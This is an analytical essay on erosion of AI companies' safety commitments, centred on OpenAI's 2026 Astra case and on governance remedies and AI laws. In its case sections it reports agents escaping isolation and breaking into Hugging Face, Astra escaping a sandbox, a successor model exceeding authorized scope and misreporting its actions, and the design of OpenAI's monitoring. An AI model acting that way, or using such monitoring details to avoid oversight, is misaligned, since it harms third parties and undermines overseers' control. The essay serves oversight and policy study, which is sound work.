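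Finally, a justified change depends on a factual claim, so the company should be able to name an observation that would disprove the claim and lead it to restore the old rule. Managers who mainly want the release have more reason to avoid naming one than managers who trust their evidence.

### What OpenAI had promised

OpenAI's handling of Astra in 2026 is a good case for these questions. Within a few weeks, the company found that a model might have crossed its highest threshold, slowed its work, and announced that it would rewrite the rule.

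In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI wrote that it would "halt further development" if a model reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, until the company had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. It said the same about biological and chemical weapons and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal.

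Read literally, the halt ends when OpenAI specifies the Critical standard for safeguards, although another passage also requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development. The framework describes a High standard but leaves the Critical one for later, so outsiders could not have checked whether a given set of protections was enough. If OpenAI only forecasts that a model will become Critical, the framework requires extra safeguards and "extreme caution" but does not mention a halt. OpenAI also wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level.

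### The Hugging Face incident and the August pause

In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though nobody had told them to target it. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the agents were running with reduced safeguards so that staff could measure their full abilities. They got around the controls meant to isolate them and also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

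*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that chief scientist Jakub Pachocki told reporters OpenAI was not monitoring the model involved because it had underestimated what the model could do. The company then began to strengthen its isolation and monitoring. Astra, a different and still unreleased model, was not involved.

On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cybersecurity abilities. It had reached this conclusion the night before, from preliminary tests and expert assessments. OpenAI paused only the internal activities that fell short of its stricter security controls, and it extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* describes the slowdown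 as required by the framework and adds that OpenAI voluntarily informed the White House.

OpenAI's statements between August 7 and September 1 show how partial the pause was:

| Work | When it stopped | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access | Immediately after the Hugging Face incident | Some resumed under new controls, while others needed more changes |
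| Reinforcement learning on the newest models meant for release | For two weeks after the incident | Smaller-scale work continued under stricter controls |
| Astra activities below the new security requirements | August 7 | A significant number were still on hold on August 18 |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Before August 18 | Restarted on August 28 |
| Some smaller experimental training runs | Not stated | Still on hold on September 1 |

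Much of this followed from the break-in, so it is hard to tell how much of it the threshold caused. Days before the Astra announcement, an OpenAI employee told the audience at the Black Hat security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", Axios reports. The threshold's clearest separate effect was on monitoring, which OpenAI already required for training and evaluations in which its strongest models used tools. After the finding about Astra, OpenAI extended the requirement to every other use of Astra with tools.

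OpenAI described the monitoring system on August 18. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. In the most serious cases, staff must then pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

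All this adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. A company with a fixed amount of computing could therefore run them about 17% less than before, a substantial loss for a business that competes on speed.

In the same announcement, OpenAI said it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* called this a rewrite of the company's main security document. It also reported OpenAI's view that its new measures were part of a broader tightening, not simply a reaction to the break-in.

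### Release, a shelved successor and GPT-6 Cyber

On September 1, OpenAI formally rated Astra as Critical, the first of its models to reach that level. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model had broken out of a well-protected browser's sandbox and run commands on the host computer. It had also found and used two previously unknown flaws during a test meant to involve only known ones. In the same statement, OpenAI judged that its safeguards reduced the risk enough for release.

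OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later, and in its *Safety overview* (2026) called it the most capable model it had broadly deployed. Fortune (2026) had reported that only a handful of partners would get its most advanced cybersecurity abilities at first. OpenAI acknowledged that these limits would also block some legitimate defensive work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

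On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model*). The model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one testing whether it stayed within its authorized scope and the other whether it accurately reported what it had done (Kanchwala, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

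On November 5, OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra for authorized security research. It also rated this model Critical, up from High for the previous specialized model, and restricted access to selected, approved customers. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) describes a test that surrounds a difficult task with easily compromised services that the model has no permission to attack. Without safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber exceeded its authorization in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for its predecessor. With the instructions, OpenAI observed no violations.

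### Has OpenAI published the new framework?

OpenAI does not appear to have published the rewritten framework by late November, so outsiders cannot tell whether it keeps the promise to halt. On September 28, the company argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and said it was still working on a framework to codify such practices. In early November, OpenAI's safety newsroom listed no new framework among its latest items.

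On November 18, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, an account of its safeguards during research, internal use and public release. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) says that training now takes place offline and that work stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. For research workloads, OpenAI can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. This describes current practice, which OpenAI could change without revising the framework.

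The April 2025 text is therefore still the best available evidence of what OpenAI has promised to do at the Critical level. By its own expectation, OpenAI should have updated that text before Astra reached that level.

### The six questions applied to Astra

OpenAI announced the rewrite eleven days after it found that Astra might be Critical, so the change came after a model had neared the threshold. The timing is less suspicious than it looks, because OpenAI had promised an update in April 2025. In May 2026, before the Hugging Face incident, it repeated in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that it would continue to use and evolve the Preparedness Framework. These statements show that OpenAI planned a revision, but not whether it planned to keep the halt. The new safeguards also came late, which counts against OpenAI for a different reason. Until the break-in, it had not applied its monitoring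 to every run in which a model used tools.

The evidence behind the August measures was clearly about danger, and it suggested that the danger had grown. OpenAI's models had broken into another company's systems, and Astra was better at finding and exploiting flaws than the previous model. OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays", but did not give that as a reason to relax anything. Its August and September statements did not invoke its competitor clause either.

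OpenAI had some evidence that its safeguards worked, which it needed to justify the restart and the release. In tests based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous frontier model, tried to access forbidden targets 56% of the time when running without production safeguards, while Astra never did. These results measure danger, which is the right thing to measure, but they come from OpenAI's own tests, which Astra may have recognized as tests.

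GPT-6.1 Astra provides the best evidence on whether opposite results would have led to a stricter decision. OpenAI released Astra after it did well on the company's alignment tests, but withheld its successor, GPT-6.1, after it did badly on two of them. This comes close to showing directly that the tests can stop a release. However, withholding GPT-6.1 probably cost OpenAI less than withholding Astra would have, because Astra was already on the market. It is also less certain that bad results would have stopped Astra itself, because OpenAI said in August, while work on Astra was still partly paused, that it would eventually release the model, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

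OpenAI's own leaders made all these decisions. The framework lets them reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, with oversight from a board committee. OpenAI also gains from releasing models with strong cybersecurity abilities. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*, counts GPT-6 Cyber as OpenAI's fourth such model of the year and cites a forecast that companies worldwide will spend $51.3 billion on AI cybersecurity in 2026, nearly double the 2025 figure. Limiting Astra went against this interest in the short term because it kept most customers from abilities they would have paid for.

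In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) credits OpenAI for deciding in September to withhold GPT-6.1 but argues that a private company should not decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. The objection applies equally to decisions to release a product. An evaluator can respect the September decision and still give it limited weight as evidence of how the company will decide next time, when commercial pressure may be greater.

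It is also unclear how OpenAI now organizes the people who assess these risks. The Financial Times reported in August that the company had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after the break-in, and split its work among existing teams. The company described the change as streamlining before a stock market listing, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). An OpenAI spokesperson disputed the report, saying, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and adding that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report. Both sides agree that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for separate subjects.

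Separate ownership matters because the risks overlap. OpenAI warns in its framework that a model able to bypass sandboxes and monitoring could undermine the company's ability to track every other danger. The separate owners can still coordinate through Jain, who publicly explained the decision to withhold GPT-6.1 two months after the reported change. That decision is evidence that the safety staff kept real influence, regardless of their team's name.

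Compensating measures make the biggest difference to the assessment of Astra. Protection during development is clearly higher than it was in early July, with stronger isolation, wider monitoring and more ways to stop a run. But in tests of the new controls, which OpenAI described on October 23 in *Securing our frontier model training environment*, its red-teaming agents escaped hardened virtual machines, found new routes to the internet and communicated across tasks that should have been isolated. OpenAI is still in a better position for having looked for these gaps and reported them than if it had learned of them from a break-in.

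For the public, the answer is less clear because Astra is also more dangerous. On OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%, a factor of 4.8. If a request that gets through does five times as much damage with Astra, the higher refusal rate alone does not make up for the added damage. Separate filters, account monitoring and restricted access add protection that this comparison leaves out, but attackers who invent new jailbreaks reduce that protection.

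Two other developments work against the new safeguards. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* (Patience, 2026) notes that Astra's system card, the safety report published with the model, documents a real decline in how easily people can monitor its reasoning for signs of misalignment. OpenAI's monitors rely partly on that reasoning, though the detectors that inspect internal activity may be less affected. On September 29, OpenAI (2026) amended the card to cover Dots, always-on agents that run on Astra. An agent that works all day has more opportunities to do harm than a model that answers occasional questions, so protection that was sufficient on September 3 may no longer have been sufficient four weeks later.

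OpenAI has published few conditions for reversing its decisions. If it finds evidence that its safeguards are not working, the framework commits it to checking the information and reviewing whether the safeguards are sufficient, but not to withdrawing the model. Its stated plans for Astra would all reduce restrictions. It intends to recalibrate the safeguards to reduce unnecessary interruptions and to give more defenders access, and in November it opened early access to additional organizations and individual researchers. Each of these steps may be reasonable, but each should be judged against a fixed baseline, the limits in force on September 3.

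In practice, OpenAI seems willing to stop training again. Jackson cites a Guardian report of September 27 that the company had halted training of its latest models, a month after it restarted the large run. OpenAI's October account of containment includes a section on resuming frontier training. These signs are encouraging, but both stops were at OpenAI's own discretion, and it has not said what would make it stop again.

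### Two readings

The favorable reading is that the threshold worked. OpenAI defined the Critical level before it had a model that could reach it, announced an unwelcome result within a day, slowed training and accepted expensive monitoring. According to Axios, this may be the first public example of a leading AI company slowing a model specifically because of cybersecurity concerns. OpenAI could probably also have argued for a lower rating, since neither Astra nor GPT-6 Cyber got past fully hardened targets in the company's own set of challenges, according to Riley.

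On the unfavorable reading, OpenAI rewrote the rule when it began to constrain the company. The rule called for a halt, but OpenAI paused only partially. Smaller-scale training continued, and the largest run restarted four days before OpenAI formally rated Astra as Critical. The company announced alongside the rating that its safeguards were sufficient. Astra was therefore never officially both Critical and inadequately protected, so the promise to halt never formally applied. Anthropic had removed its own pause commitment six months earlier, which makes it easier to believe that OpenAI might do the same.

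OpenAI can reasonably answer that the halt was meant to last only until it had specified adequate safeguards, and that it introduced stricter controls on the day it announced the finding. But its statements list the controls without defining the level of protection that counts as Critical. Without that definition, the condition for ending a halt is whatever OpenAI considers enough at the time.

The readings differ mainly in their baseline. Protection during development was considerably stronger than before the Hugging Face incident, but OpenAI did less than its April 2025 promise had led readers to expect, at a time when the evidence pointed to a larger danger. A strict evaluator could call those three weeks in August a brief erosion of the promised response, even though the safeguards were getting stronger. A more lenient one would accept "cannot rule out" as a stage at which the framework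 required caution but not a halt, a reading the text supports.

The evidence so far better supports the favorable reading, because OpenAI has already added the new controls and shelved the release, while the weaker rule is still only a possibility. The new framework could change that. If it defines a Critical standard and keeps a halt for models that fall short of it, the 2026 rewrite will have closed a gap. If it replaces the halt with a general promise to manage the risk, OpenAI will have removed its strongest written commitment just after the first model became subject to it. The simplest test is to apply the new text to Astra as it was on August 7 and see which work would have had to stop.

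### What public documents leave open

Nobody outside OpenAI knows what the Safety Advisory Group recommended in August, or whether leadership followed it. If the group asked for a full halt and leadership chose a partial one, the unfavorable reading would be much stronger. If the group designed the partial pause, that would count in OpenAI's favor. The framework lets employees request a summary of the group's recommendations and the test results, subject to limits for sensitive information, but it gives the public no such right.

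The counterfactual questions are even harder to answer. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 after it failed two tests, but we can't infer from this what it would have done if Astra had failed them weeks before a large launch. We also can't tell from the documents how well the safeguards work against skilled attackers who haven't yet tried to defeat them. Outside testers can reduce this uncertainty. Irregular, a security lab that tested GPT-6 Cyber, found it broadly comparable to Astra except on long tasks with many steps, while OpenAI said that it beat Astra on most cybersecurity tasks. But a comparison of two models' abilities is only weak evidence of how well OpenAI protects either of them.

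Timing would be the easiest question to resolve. OpenAI had planned to update its framework long before August, and it presumably has dated drafts. A draft from before August 7 that already changed the halt would show that Astra did not prompt the change. If a draft from that period kept the halt and the final version drops it, that would suggest Astra did prompt the change.

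## Company rules that slow or stop erosion

OpenAI may have fully intended in April 2025 to halt work on any Critical model, and still have found in August 2026 that a partial pause suited it better. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described this kind of problem, called time inconsistency, in 1977. The best plan to announce in advance can be the wrong one to carry out later, even if nobody has changed their aims or learned anything new.

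In one of their examples, a government wants nobody to live on a flood plain, so it announces that it will never build dams there. If people believe this, they settle elsewhere and nobody needs a dam. But once a town stands on the plain, protecting it is worth the cost, so the government builds the dams. People who foresee this settle on the plain from the start.

Suppose an AI company promises not to release a dangerous model until certain safeguards are ready. The promise attracts customers and staff worth $300 million. The company estimates a 20% chance that it will have to delay a release, which would cost $400 million, so the promise has an expected cost of $80 million and is well worth making. Three years later, a dangerous model is ready before the safeguards. The company has already received the promise's benefits. If it weighs only the remaining costs, it will break the promise,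 because keeping it would cost $400 million and breaking it would cost perhaps $150 million in lost trust.

If engineers expect their leaders to give way, they have less reason to finish the safeguards on time, which makes it more likely that the model will be ready before the safeguards. Anthropic considers the pressure on staff to meet such deadlines, which it calls a "forcing function", one of the past successes of its safety policy.

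The company's standard stays the same until the day keeping it would hurt the company, whereas in the moving-average model disappointing results lower it gradually. The company can prevent the breach by arranging to lose more if it breaks the promise or less if it keeps it, or by giving the decision to someone who loses nothing from a delay. Many governments did the last of these to control inflation when they let independent central banks set interest rates.

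A rule that nobody can change would remain too strict if the company learned that the danger was smaller than it had thought. Ideally, a company could change a rule because of evidence about danger but not because of commercial pressure. No single mechanism achieves this well, and each works against only some causes of drift.

### A cap on cumulative loosening

A company can counter erosion through small steps by fixing a baseline and capping how far all later changes combined may lower its standard. Exceeding that cap requires a decision by a higher body, such as the board.

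In the earlier example, a standard of 90 falls by 0.9 with each release because managers keep accepting results slightly below it. Without a cap, the standard falls as follows:

| Release | Standard afterwards | Latest fall | Total fall since the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 85.5 | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| 6 | 84.6 | 0.9 | 5.4 |
| 20 | 72 | 0.9 | 18 |

The change at the sixth release would take the total past a 5-point cap, so the managers cannot make it on their own. A 5-point limit on each change would never have applied.

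The easiest way to defeat a cap is to move the baseline. If the board approves the sixth change and resets the baseline to 84.6, it doesn't have to approve another change until the twelfth release, and after another reset, the eighteenth. If it approves those changes too, the standard still falls to 72 after 20 releases, and the cap has only added three board discussions. If the board keeps the original baseline, it has to approve each of the last 15 changes, and it sees the full drop from 90 each time.

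The company must also decide how tightening counts toward the cap. If the cap limits the net distance from the baseline, a company that raises its standard to 100 after an incident can then lower it by 15 points without breaching the cap. If the cap adds up every loosening and ignores tightening, a standard that rises and falls by 2 points three times will breach it, even though the standard ends where it began. Net distance is probably the better measure, as long as the company raises the baseline after any tightening it means to keep.

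Most safety policies contain few numbers to cap, but a company can cap outcomes instead. It could list ten hypothetical models that the baseline policy would have blocked, and require board approval for any change that brings the total allowed above one. For refusal limits, it can get a number directly by testing the model on a fixed set of prompts.

Neither Anthropic's policy nor OpenAI's has a cumulative cap. The closest equivalent is Anthropic's promise to keep its protections against chemical and biological weapons "equally or more robust" over time, which in effect caps weakening at zero. For its other safeguards, Anthropic reports changes since the previous Risk Report, so the baseline moves every three to six months. Under the policy, the company should try hard to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase risk, but a long series of insignificant increases would satisfy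 that wording.

A written minimum also needs checking. According to Constantin, Anthropic disclosed in its August Risk Report that contractors' exchanges had run without bioweapon filters, and it downgraded its own February verdict. The report worked as a check, but only after 11 months.

### Who may loosen a rule, and when

Making rules easier to tighten than to loosen addresses time inconsistency, because the people under pressure to release a model can't loosen the rules on their own. Suppose a board approves 50% of the changes that would erode safety thresholds and 90% of the justified ones. If a second body that judges equally well must also agree, and decides independently, 25% of the eroding changes and 81% of the justified ones pass. If the second body relies on the same briefing as the board, it will repeat many of the board's mistakes, and the share of eroding changes that pass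 will rise towards 50%.

Each company uses the same procedure to loosen its rules as to tighten them. Anthropic requires board approval, and OpenAI's leadership decides. Anthropic's procedure is stricter when it justifies a release largely by the risk other companies' models already pose. The Risk Report then needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and it must compare rivals' safeguards with Anthropic's and describe what the company has done to encourage regulation.

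A company can get around a stricter procedure for loosening its rules by calling the change a clarification or by putting it in a document with several improvements. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy combined new reporting duties with the removal of the pause commitment. A board that votes on such a document as a whole can't accept the improvements and reject the loosening, so each loosening needs its own vote.

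A ban on amendments while a model is under evaluation stops a company from rewriting a rule to let that model through. But if a company evaluates eight models a year, one after another, for six weeks each, a literal ban would leave it only four weeks a year to amend any rule. Judging each model by the rules in force when its training began is more practical, because a loosened rule then applies only to models whose training starts after the change. The company can still apply tighter rules immediately.

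OpenAI came close to doing this when it rated Astra under the existing framework after announcing a revision. Using the old framework constrained the company less than it might have, because that framework didn't define the safeguards a Critical model needs.

The ban also fails if a company reinterprets a rule instead of amending it. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests in advance, so it can't choose the passing score after seeing the result. But its final decision on whether a model has crossed a capability threshold also depends on a broader judgment of the evidence. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer decides how to interpret the policy. Recording such interpretations in a dated log and applying the ban to them as well as to amendments would mostly solve this problem.

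### Waivers that expire

Waivers accumulate because ending one takes effort. With an expiry date, keeping one takes effort instead. If a company grants one permanent waiver a month, it has 24 after two years. If each waiver lasts three months, it never has more than three. But if managers renew 80% of waivers at each expiry, about 12 are in force after two years, so expiry achieves only about half of the possible reduction. Each renewal should therefore require new reasons and a more senior signature.

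In the Hugging Face incident, much depended on an exception that reduced the safeguards on the agents under test. After retrospective testing, OpenAI concluded that the production safeguards it had at the time would probably have prevented the break-in. The exception was reasonable, because testers can't measure how well a model attacks if it refuses to. But such an exception should end with the test and require stronger isolation while it lasts.

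After the break-in, OpenAI stopped the riskier research workloads and then, by its own account, examined each one to decide whether it could safely resume. This was the right default because a workload that nobody examined stayed off.

Expiry dates work only for exceptions that someone has recorded. If nobody had recorded the missing filters on the contractors' exchanges as a waiver, no expiry date would have prompted anyone to turn them back on. Unrecorded exceptions need automatic checks that each safeguard is running.

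### Separating testing from release

People responsible for shipping a model on time have a reason to read an ambiguous test result favorably. A company can reduce this bias by giving testers their own budget and managers, and by not tying their pay to release dates. These measures fail if the testers see only the evidence the releasing team gives them, as happened with NASA's reviewers, or if one executive who wants the release settles every dispute.

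At OpenAI, the separation was incomplete even before the disputed changes to its Preparedness team in July. Constantin writes that the team both assessed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them, so it had a stake in finding that the containment worked. People who understand a danger are well placed to design protection against it, but someone else should then test that protection.

At Anthropic, internal experts assess the risks and draft the Risk Report, and the company asks other staff to look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the decision, then send it to the board and the trust with the staff's feedback. This lets the board see internal disagreement, but usually only after the decision. The August report also contains a section called "Claude's review of this risk assessment", according to Anthropic's table of contents. This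 review may find errors, but it isn't independent because the assessment covers the risks of Claude models.

### Near misses, redlines and staff reports

A rule that every near miss triggers a review prevents staff from counting lucky escapes as successes. The company has to define near misses in advance, or people will decide after each event that it wasn't serious enough to count. Reviews also have to be short. A team that honestly reports five near misses a year loses ten weeks if each review stops releases for two weeks, but only ten days if each takes two days. If reporting delays releases by ten weeks a year, the team will soon start classifying near misses as something else.

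OpenAI's two-week training pause in the summer shows that an incident can halt training, but the pause followed an actual break-in, and the company's leaders chose it. The new monitoring system is closer to an automatic trigger, since staff must pause an activity if they can't quickly dismiss a serious alert. OpenAI's April 2025 framework gave safety drills lower priority than continuous attacks on the company's own safeguards. Those attacks reveal weaknesses in the safeguards, but they don't test whether people know what to do when safeguards fail, as drills do. Nobody can show that more drills would have changed what happened at Hugging Face.

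Public redlines, which mark the changes between versions of a policy, make it harder for a company to change the policy without anyone noticing. They can also improve the text. After Anthropic published version 3.0 of its policy, readers pointed out two unclear passages, and Anthropic revised both within six weeks. The company also keeps an archive of former safety goals with their original wording and target dates, so it can't quietly replace an ambitious goal with an easier one.

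Anthropic may publish a new version on the day it takes effect, which gives critics no chance to object beforehand. Requiring 30 days' notice before any loosening would fix this. Each redline also shows only the changes from the previous version, so the company should publish a second one showing all changes since version 1.0.

Outsiders can't see most changes to filters, tests and exceptions, so a company also depends on its staff to report them. Anthropic accepts anonymous reports of possible violations of its policy and promises to protect those who make them from retaliation. At least one executive who does not report to the Responsible Scaling Officer can receive these reports, and a board member can receive complaints about the officer. The board gets a quarterly update on the reports, including those that turned out to be unfounded. In March 2026, Anthropic published an expanded procedure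 that also lets staff make informal inquiries.

A problem is much more likely to be reported when more people know about it. Suppose each person who knows has a 0.5% chance of reporting it. The chance of at least one report is then about 10% if 20 people know, 63% if 200 know (the minimum number of employees who must see Anthropic's full Risk Report), and 99% if 1,000 know. These figures assume that people decide independently. If they all fear the same manager, having many witnesses helps much less.

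The Future of Life Institute reported that only two of nine companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, had published a whistleblowing policy. Even the best policies scored at or near zero on investigation standards. The institute's reviewers also found that conduct at several companies did not match their policies. Their examples include retaliation complaints at Google DeepMind, and Meta's enforcement of an agreement that barred a person from criticizing the company. Anthropic's policy requires the company to tell its board about a substantiated report that involves a material safety risk, but lets the company choose whether to tell the public.

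### Who can stop a release

These rules are only as strong as the people who enforce them. The documents of Anthropic and OpenAI give four bodies or officials the following powers:

| Body or official | Main powers | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | Approves releases with the chief executive, interprets the policy and proposes changes | Needs the board to change the policy |
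| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Can demand an outside review, approves the reviewers, and must approve Risk Reports that rely heavily on rivals' risks | Has no veto over policy changes |
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Assesses models and safeguards and recommends what to do | Cannot block leadership's decision |
| OpenAI's board | Can reverse a decision or order a different one | Has no fixed duty to review each release |

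Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer can propose a looser rule, interpret it and approve a release under it, which is a lot of influence for one member of staff. The company's alternative reporting channels partly make up for this, but it would be safer to have someone else interpret the rules.

The trust is the most independent of the four. Its members hold no equity and are independent of management and investors, according to Anthropic (2026), so they lose nothing personally from a delay. In July they appointed Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US central bank. Governments use central banks to counter time inconsistency. The trust also comments publicly at the end of Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026).

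There is little evidence that the trust uses its powers. The trust gained the right to demand outside reviews only in April 2026. Anthropic's changelog lists only the changes that passed, so it doesn't show how many proposals the board or the trust rejected or softened. A yearly count of rejected proposals would show how many were turned down without disclosing anything sensitive.

OpenAI's advisory group is weaker by design. Leadership appoints its members and chair, members serve one-year terms, and OpenAI specifies that the group can't "filibuster". *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* points out that the April 2025 framework didn't name the members. The Future of Life Institute recommends removing leadership's power to override the group. This would help less than it seems to, because leaders could still decline to reappoint members who had refused a release. Longer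 terms and appointment by the board would give members more freedom.

A reasonable argument for the override is that leaders may have to act quickly in an emergency, but they need speed mainly to stop something. OpenAI could let its leaders be stricter than the group recommends whenever they like, but require the board's agreement before they are more lenient.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, no longer sits on the board's safety committee, which oversees his release decisions. The company announced the change in September 2024 and said that Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, would chair the committee.

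OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest example of an internal standard stopping a release. Jackson describes the decision as seemingly unilateral, so no regulator appears to have forced it. But it is unclear whether the advisory group recommended the decision, or whether leadership would have made it without the group, so the case provides little evidence about the group's power.

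The Future of Life Institute found it unclear which internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a release independently of executive leadership. It recommended an executive risk officer and an independent audit. The finding rests on public material and company survey answers, so the company may have internal arrangements that the institute did not see. But a body that outsiders can't identify puts less pressure on leaders, because nobody outside the company can ask whether it agreed to a release.

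### Do strict rules encourage denial?

Strict rules can preserve early mistakes. Anthropic set its first threshold for self-copying partly as a stopgap while it learned more, and later concluded that the abilities the threshold described didn't require stronger safeguards. In 2024, it replaced placeholder tests of autonomy with ones it considered better, then had to list the change as a possible breach because the policy could be read as requiring an amendment first. Anthropic now calls specific lists of controls for future models "overly rigid".

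Strict rules also give a company a reason to deny that a model has crossed a threshold. In the earlier example, the company could avoid the $400 million delay by breaking its promise, at a cost of $150 million. If the test results are ambiguous, it could instead declare that the threshold hasn't been crossed. If a false denial has a 25% chance of being discovered and would then cost the same $150 million, its expected cost is $37.5 million, which makes denial the cheapest option.

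Harsher penalties don't solve this on their own. If the penalty rises to $600 million, openly breaking the rule costs more than the delay, but claiming that the rule didn't apply still has an expected cost of only $150 million, so the company would do that instead.

Several thresholds that each require modest safeguards work better than one that requires expensive safeguards. Suppose the company replaces the single threshold with four earlier ones, each requiring safeguards that cost $100 million. With the $600 million penalty, admitting that it has crossed a threshold is now cheaper than denying it at every step. Anthropic acknowledges that it may be sensible to supplement its AI research threshold with earlier or more easily measured ones that require less demanding safeguards, but it has not yet added them to its policy.

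Another solution is to attach duties to something easier to establish than the threshold. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable, so it didn't have to settle whether Opus 4.6 had crossed the AI research threshold before assessing the danger. This works well for reports, which take fairly little work. If the duty were to delay a release, a company would be more tempted to dispute that a new model was clearly more capable.

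To correct early mistakes without allowing erosion, a company can run the old and new tests side by side on its next two models. If a model passes the new test but fails the old one, the board has to decide which test is right. Testing twice takes longer, but it lets the board decide from actual results instead of a prediction. A cap on the size of changes also helps, because it allows small corrections and requires stronger evidence only for large ones.

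Replacing a threshold with a demand for a "strong argument" is less satisfactory, because it reduces the incentive to deny a crossing mainly by making it harder to tell when one has occurred. Anthropic admits that developers' views of good risk assessment may differ greatly. The approach can work only if someone independent of the company judges the argument, because the company wants to release the model.

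Finally, a company can repeal any of these rules, and repeal could become the easiest way around them. The company should therefore require the same approval for repealing a cap, an expiry date or a reporting channel as for any other loosening. At Anthropic, the trust would be the natural body to veto such changes, because its members gain nothing from a faster release. For now, the board has to consult the trust but can go ahead without its consent.

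## Laws, outside review and agreements between companies

A company can repeal its own rules but not a law. How well an outside rule prevents erosion depends on what it fixes. Some rules fix the threshold, so that only a regulator can move it. Others require a company to set a threshold and keep to it, and some only require it to disclose any change. The AI laws of California and New York let the company choose the level of the threshold. European law goes somewhat further, because a regulator can dispute whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

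### What the laws require

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies mainly to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these companies must write, publish and comply with a framework describing their thresholds for catastrophic risk and their safeguards. A catastrophe here means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The bill prescribes no particular standards, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

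The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a company that makes a "material modification" to its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. DLA Piper (2025) points out that the law does not define "material modification". Companies may redact trade secrets and security details, but they must describe what they removed and keep the full text for five years.

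New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and has the same 30-day rule. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires companies to describe "in detail" how they handle their thresholds, which leaves less room for vagueness than the California wording. It also creates an office that can write further rules, including one that would require companies to send it their frameworks. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

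The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. Providers can show they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published by the European Commission, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list.

The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lets signatories set their own tiers of risk, but requires them to justify the tiers and describe the safeguards each would need. When a company updates its safety framework, it must include a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed. It must also give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of the updated framework within five business days of confirming the update. Companies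 must reassess their frameworks every 12 months, or sooner if, for example, a near miss involving their own or a similar model suggests that a risk is unacceptable.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it fixes | The duty to have a framework and follow it | The same | The duty to reduce systemic risk, with tiers the company sets |
| When the framework changes | Publish it with a justification within 30 days, if the change is material | The same | Explain every change, and send the full text to the AI Office within five business days |
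| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Duties since August 2, 2025, enforcement since August 2, 2026 |

*Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) gives the European dates. Enforcement starts in 2027 for models that were already on the market when the duties began, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Article 101 of the EU AI Act sets the penalty.

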